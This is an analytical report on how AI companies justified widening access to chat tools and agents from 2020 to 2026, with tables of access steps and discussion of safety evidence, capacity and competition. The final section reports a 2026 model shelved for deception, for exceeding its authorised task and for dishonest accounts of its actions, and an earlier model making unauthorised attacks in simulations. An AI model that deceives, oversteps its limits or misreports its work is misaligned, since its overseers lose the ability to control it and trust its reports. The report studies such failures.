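| 21 Feb 2023 | Bing Chat: 6 turns per session, 60 per day | Demand | No |
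| 24 Feb 2023 | Bing Chat: 100 turns per day | None | No |
| 4 Mar 2023 | Bing Chat: 8 turns per session | Safety evidence, or product quality | No |
| 7 Mar 2023 | Bing Chat: 120 turns per day | None | No |
| 8 Mar 2023 | Bing Chat: 10 turns per session | Product quality, or safety assurance | No |
| 13 Mar 2023 | Bing Chat: 15 turns per session, 150 per day | None | No |
| 28 Mar 2023 | Bing Chat: 20 turns per session, 200 per day | Product quality, or safety assurance | No |
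| 4 May 2023 | Bing Chat: no waitlist | Demand, or safety assurance | No |
| 12 May 2023 | Plugins and browsing: all Plus subscribers | None | No |
| 17 May 2023 | Bing Chat: no account needed | None | No |
| 1 June 2023 | Bing Chat: 30 turns per session, 300 per day | None | No |
| 22 June 2023 | Browsing: mobile app | None | No |
| 6 July 2023 | Code Interpreter: all Plus subscribers | None | No |
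| 6 July 2023 | Function calling: GPT-4 for established developers | Computing capacity | No |
| 25 July 2023 | Bing Chat: first Chrome and Safari users | None | No |
| 3 Aug 2023 | Code Interpreter: several files at once | Product quality | No |
| 27 Sept 2023 | Browsing: relaunch | Product quality, demand or safety evidence | No |
| 17 Oct 2023 | Browsing: end of beta | None | No |
| 6 Nov 2023 | Browsing and data analysis: usable together | Demand | No |
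| By 15 Nov 2023 | GPTs: all Plus subscribers | None | No |
| 1 Dec 2023 | Bing Chat: general availability | Demand | No |
| 13 Dec 2023 | GPTs and other paid tools: new subscribers again | Computing capacity | No |
| 16 Jan 2024 | Copilot: no daily cap | None | No |
| 2 Apr 2024 | Copilot for Microsoft 365: no turn limits | None | No |
| 4 Apr 2024 | Claude tool use: public beta | None | No |
| 13 May 2024 | Browsing, data analysis and GPTs: free users | Company mission | No |
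| 30 May 2024 | Claude tool use: general availability | Product quality, or demand | No |
| 31 Oct 2024 | ChatGPT search: paying users | Product quality, or demand | No |
| 16 Dec 2024 | ChatGPT search: all logged-in users | Product quality, or demand | No |
| 5 Feb 2025 | ChatGPT search: no account needed | None | No |
| 3 June 2025 | Codex: internet access, and Plus subscribers | Product quality | No |
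| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent: Plus and Team subscribers | Product quality, or safety evidence | Yes |
| 8 Aug 2025 | ChatGPT agent: Enterprise and Edu | None | No |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude for Chrome: all Max subscribers | Safety evidence | Yes |
| 18 Dec 2025 | Claude for Chrome: all paid plans | None | No |
| By 26 Jan 2026 | ChatGPT's code tool: package installation | None | No |
| 7 May 2026 | Workspace agents: customers with their own encryption keys | None | No |
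| 22 May 2026 | Workspace agents: general availability | None, or safety evidence | No |
| 18 June 2026 | ChatGPT: users choose how often it asks for approval | Product quality | No |
| 19 Aug 2026 | Claude computer use: general availability | Product quality, or demand | No |
| 25 Aug 2026 | ChatGPT: unattended work on signed-in sites | Product quality | No |
| 14 Sept 2026 | ChatGPT: fewer approvals for new health connections | Demand | No |
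| 28 Oct 2026 | Dots: text messages for US Pro subscribers | Safety assurance | No |

OpenAI's appeal to its mission in May 2024 fits none of the six categories, so it has its own label. The other doubtful cases matter more. For instance, Microsoft's statement on ending the Bing Chat waitlist mixed demand with a safety assurance. OpenAI relaunched browsing after a specific fix, which could count as safety evidence, although the fix mainly helped publishers.

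The next table counts the statements three ways. The first column puts each statement in the category that fits it best. The second moves every doubtful statement towards safety where the table allows it. The third moves them towards demand and also counts Microsoft's new Bing prompt as a quality improvement.

| Category | Best fit | Favouring safety | Favouring demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evidence | 2 | 5 | 1 |
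| Safety assurance | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Demand | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Computing capacity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Product quality | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Company mission | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 20 | 19 | 20 |

The number of cases in which companies justified wider access by demand can double depending on how one reads a few sentences about "feedback". The number justified by safety evidence ranges from one to five. Under every reading, the largest category is cases in which companies gave no reason.

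OpenAI made 24 of the 43 widenings, and the best-fit count puts none of them under safety evidence. It puts one of Microsoft's 14 there and one of Anthropic's five, though Anthropic has too few entries for a firm comparison. None of the 29 widenings in 2023 and 2024 came with a published safety result for the tool. The only two that did were in 2025, and both involved agents that click and type in a browser, where a mistake can cost the user money.

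A simple count also gives 20 extra Bing turns a day the same weight as tools for all of ChatGPT's free users. Ten of the 43 steps changed only Microsoft's turn limits. Of the other 33, 14 have no stated reason, so the overall result is similar. The steps that reached the most people don't look better supported. Microsoft justified the open preview mainly by popularity, and OpenAI justified free access to its tools by its mission.

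Improving a product's quality can also make it safer, since an agent that clicks the right button more often also sends fewer emails to the wrong person. But when the companies described quality, they rarely mentioned hostile web pages.

### Two waitlists that ended on safety grounds

When OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API on 11 June 2020, it admitted only selected customers. OpenAI (2020) said it was starting with a private beta because it couldn't anticipate every consequence of the technology. Developers also had to pass a review before releasing an application to the public. OpenAI asked them how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how they would deal with misuse. It considered applications especially easy to abuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

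The waitlist ended on 18 November 2021, after 525 days. OpenAI (2021) credited "safety progress", including models that followed instructions better, a service for more truthful answers, a free content filter, and ways to review applications and monitor misuse. It kept some restrictions. For example, it banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

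That list is the weaker kind of safety evidence, because OpenAI did not report how often the filter missed something or whether misuse had fallen. OpenAI had plenty of experience to draw on, since by March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, which produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat.

In March 2022, OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that it had ended the waitlist after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. It also wrote that it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. Without knowing how many others OpenAI missed, it is hard to tell whether that number reflects good detection, a lot of misuse, or both.

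According to the same document, OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output because it feared that people would generate long, misleading articles. In a pilot study, the caps had little effect on how often users broke its rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger, since they could draw attention to misleading content that already existed. It gave no figures from the pilot, but its account explains why a limit may be unnecessary better than almost any in the table.

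DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, moved faster. OpenAI first showed it to a small group in April 2022 and ended the waitlist on 28 September, a date that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) confirms. Counting from the announcement on 6 April, the wait was 175 days, a third as long as for GPT-3. It had three main steps:

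| Step | People admitted | Published support |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2022 | Up to 1,000 a week | Rate of suspected and confirmed rule violations |
| 20 July 2022 | 1 million over several weeks | A list of fixes, and a test of diversity in images |
| 28 September 2022 | Anyone in the sign-up queue or outside it | Better filters and detection, without figures |

The May figures are the most useful. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had created over three million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and its reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flagged as violations. Confirmed violations therefore made up less than 0.015% of downloaded or shared images, or fewer than about one in 6,700. This rate leaves out violations that OpenAI's system missed and images that users neither downloaded nor shared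 publicly, but an outsider could still compare it with a later rate.

OpenAI gave no such rate when it widened access. In July, it reported that users were twelve times as likely to say that images included people of diverse backgrounds after a change to the system, and it said that its improvements had helped it gain the confidence to invite more users. But this result concerned bias and did not show whether people were making more violent or deceptive pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced more accurate filters and a ban on uploading realistic faces, but gave no results for either.

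By September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day. If the May rate of confirmed violations had applied to all of those images, there would have been up to 300 violations a day. OpenAI said that learning from real use had improved its safety systems enough to allow wider access. It may well have had an up-to-date rate, and publishing it would have been more informative in September than in May because so many more people were about to join.

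OpenAI was evidently able to publish evidence from a small trial, although it did not do so for plugins or Code Interpreter. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* analysed more than 100,000 requests from the image generator's alpha and found public figures in fewer than 2.6% of the images, or about 3,500. DALL·E 3 entered beta in ChatGPT on 16 October 2023. Browsing left beta the next day, with no explanation from OpenAI.

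### Do capacity and competition explain the dates better?

A company's stated reason for widening access is more convincing if it explains the timing. OpenAI's safety argument for DALL·E 2 is plausible but doesn't explain why the waitlist ended in September. VentureBeat pointed out that Midjourney, a rival image generator, had entered open beta in mid-July and that Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, in August. Better filters may have made OpenAI willing to open DALL·E 2, while competition gave it more reason to act soon. A waitlist also protects the public less once people can get a similar tool elsewhere.

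Computing capacity explains some release dates quite well. When GPT-4 reached ChatGPT Plus on 14 March 2023, OpenAI said it would adjust the message cap according to demand so that every subscriber could try the model. Browsing ran on GPT-4, so the cap probably restricted that tool too. In late May, Altman reportedly told developers that a chip shortage was holding back OpenAI's plans. Within 13 days in July, the company opened Code Interpreter to all subscribers and the GPT-4 API to established developers, and doubled the message cap.

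A larger supply of chips may explain this cluster, particularly as OpenAI tied the next stage of API access to computing power. However, there is no public record of a chip delivery in June or July, and a company might also release several things together before the summer holidays. The link to chips is much clearer for the December 2023 reopening of subscriptions, because Altman himself cited GPUs as the reason.

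Microsoft's early limits may have had a similar cause. When the company raised Bing Chat's session limit to eight turns but kept the daily limit at 100, gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* noted that the service was still slow and sometimes failed. It suggested that heavy load might be why the daily limit had not changed. Microsoft raised the daily limit to 120 about three days later, so any capacity shortage was either brief or not decisive.

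Computing capacity can't explain the steps that added little load, such as when OpenAI removed the beta label from browsing and Microsoft relabeled Bing Chat as generally available.

Competition would explain the timing in spring 2023 well, since Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all made large announcements within nine days. On 4 May Microsoft removed the Bing Chat waitlist. In the same post, it reported that Bing's share of the search market was growing and promised plugins from outside companies such as OpenTable and Wolfram|Alpha, which both already had plugins in OpenAI's alpha. Google announced its Bard upgrades a few days later, and on 12 May OpenAI gave plugins and browsing to every Plus subscriber.

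Microsoft was OpenAI's largest partner and said the two companies were working together on plugins, but Bing users who could book restaurants for free would have had less reason to pay for ChatGPT Plus. If OpenAI had kept plugins in alpha until the summer, Microsoft might have offered a similar feature to the public first.

An explanation based on competition can fit almost any release date in 2023, because a rival had nearly always just announced something. Competition probably affected how long companies were willing to wait, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft raised its turn limits in small steps instead of all at once.

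### The warning to Microsoft

Competition may also have outweighed a specific safety objection. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* called the warning prescient, given the chatbot's erratic behaviour in February. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* told the same story more harshly. These and other retellings all rely on the Journal's reporting, so they don't add independent support.

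The same report describes rivalry between the partners. OpenAI had released ChatGPT while Microsoft was still building its own chatbot, and some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder", according to DT Next. Others thought Bing could benefit from what OpenAI had learned from the public's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's advice to slow down may have been sincere, but the company had a popular chatbot of its own on the market.

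Microsoft says its work on GPT-4 began in late summer 2022 with attempts to provoke harmful replies from the unprotected model, roughly half a year before Bing Chat opened. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, later said the company had first built a "safety harness" but could not do all the alignment work in the lab, according to an account carried by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer security response centre. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had told the New York Times reporter in February that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

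If OpenAI did warn Microsoft about strange replies, it was possible to discover this particular problem before launch, as the November 2022 complaint from India also suggests. The stronger defence of Microsoft is that it loosened the turn caps gradually afterwards. The warning concerned the launch, so it doesn't show that those later increases were reckless.

### How much is unpublished evidence worth?

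The table records only what companies said in public, and they may have known much more. Microsoft had metrics for harmful content, jailbreaks and "ungrounded" answers, which contain claims that the chatbot's sources don't support. It reported that ungrounded answers seemed more common when people asked for calculations, financial data, or exact dates and prices. It would hardly know that without having measured it, but it didn't publish the numbers.

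Months of use without serious harm are also evidence of safety, and a statistical rule of thumb shows roughly how strong that evidence is. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*.

If 1,000 testers use a new tool every day for 50 days and nothing serious goes wrong, the rate of serious incidents over those 50,000 days of use is probably below one in 16,700. At a rate just below that limit, a tool with a million daily users could still have nearly 60 serious incidents a day. A small alpha can therefore rule out common failures but gives little evidence about rare ones. Half a billion chats, the number Microsoft reported in May 2023, would rule out failures more frequent than about one in 167 million chats if none had gone seriously wrong.

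This reasoning assumes that the company notices every incident. A user who gets a rude answer may post it online, but a user whose email an attacker has stolen may never find out. It also assumes that the tool will face the same conditions once more people have access. That is doubtful for prompt injection, because few criminals will bother to write hostile web pages for a tool with 1,000 users. An alpha with no known incidents is therefore stronger evidence that the tool is safe from accidents than that it is safe from attacks.

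Outsiders have another reason not to assume that the unpublished evidence was strong. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its internal studies of its models' effects on society had often raised "more questions than answers". It also said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. It published DALL·E 2's violation rate two months later, but nothing comparable when it widened access to its tools in 2023.

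Companies have some reason to keep safety results secret. Detailed results might show attackers which methods work, and a rival or journalist could quote an unflattering rate out of context. But a company can publish an overall rate without describing any attacks, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2 in 2022 and Operator in 2025, and as Anthropic did for Claude for Chrome. If security had been the only obstacle, I would expect more companies to have done the same.

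Results published after a decision don't give outsiders enough to judge it, because none of the three companies said in advance what number would justify wider access. Without such a threshold, a company can treat almost any improvement as sufficient. OpenAI planned in 2022 to admit DALL·E 2 users faster as it gained confidence, and in March 2023 it promised wider access to plugins as it learned more. Anthropic came closest to setting a threshold when it said it wanted the success rate of attacks on Claude for Chrome much closer to zero, but it named no figure.

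A fixed threshold can target the wrong danger. In 2020 OpenAI worried mainly that GPT-3 would be used for disinformation. If it had promised to end the waitlist once it could control long misleading articles, that threshold would not have covered other misuse it later found, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI also found that the standard academic tests often missed the misuse it saw in practice.

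That is a good argument for revising thresholds, but a weaker one for having none. A company could announce a provisional figure, then explain when and why it changed. The critics have the better case on publication, since the companies have already shown that they can publish.

### A model that failed its tests

A safety test stopped an OpenAI release in September 2026. On the 28th, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala,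 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

Canceling the model put OpenAI at a visible disadvantage. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. The cancellation came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. A company that cites a failed test while giving up an advantage is more believable than one that cites safety progress while gaining customers.

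OpenAI had some safety measures in place before GPT-6.1. Its safety overview of the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. It restarted one of the larger runs on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. These measures are closer to a rule set in advance than anything OpenAI announced for plugins, though press accounts of GPT-6.1 include neither its scores nor the score it needed.

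Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but objected to a private company making that decision. OpenAI plans to build later models on the same base, and outsiders have to take its word that it will fix the problems. Rejecting one model also doesn't guarantee that the models a company releases are safe. Jackson noted that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

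OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1. The card has a separate section on deception.

The comparison with browsing or plugins is only partial. OpenAI can test whether a model lies about its work by giving it invented tasks in a closed environment. But much of a tool's danger comes from other people's websites and the accounts that users connect, which are harder to imitate. Customers who did not get GPT-6.1 also still had GPT-6, whereas a subscriber who did not get Code Interpreter in 2023 had no earlier version to use instead. Finally, OpenAI was deciding whether to launch GPT-6.1, while the 43 steps in the table concern tools that some people were already using.

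The two decisions overlap in that both evaluations GPT-6.1 failed mattered mainly because of the tools it would have used. A model that can only write text has few ways to exceed its authority, but OpenAI had intended GPT-6.1 for ChatGPT and Codex, where it would have had a browser, a terminal and access to people's files.
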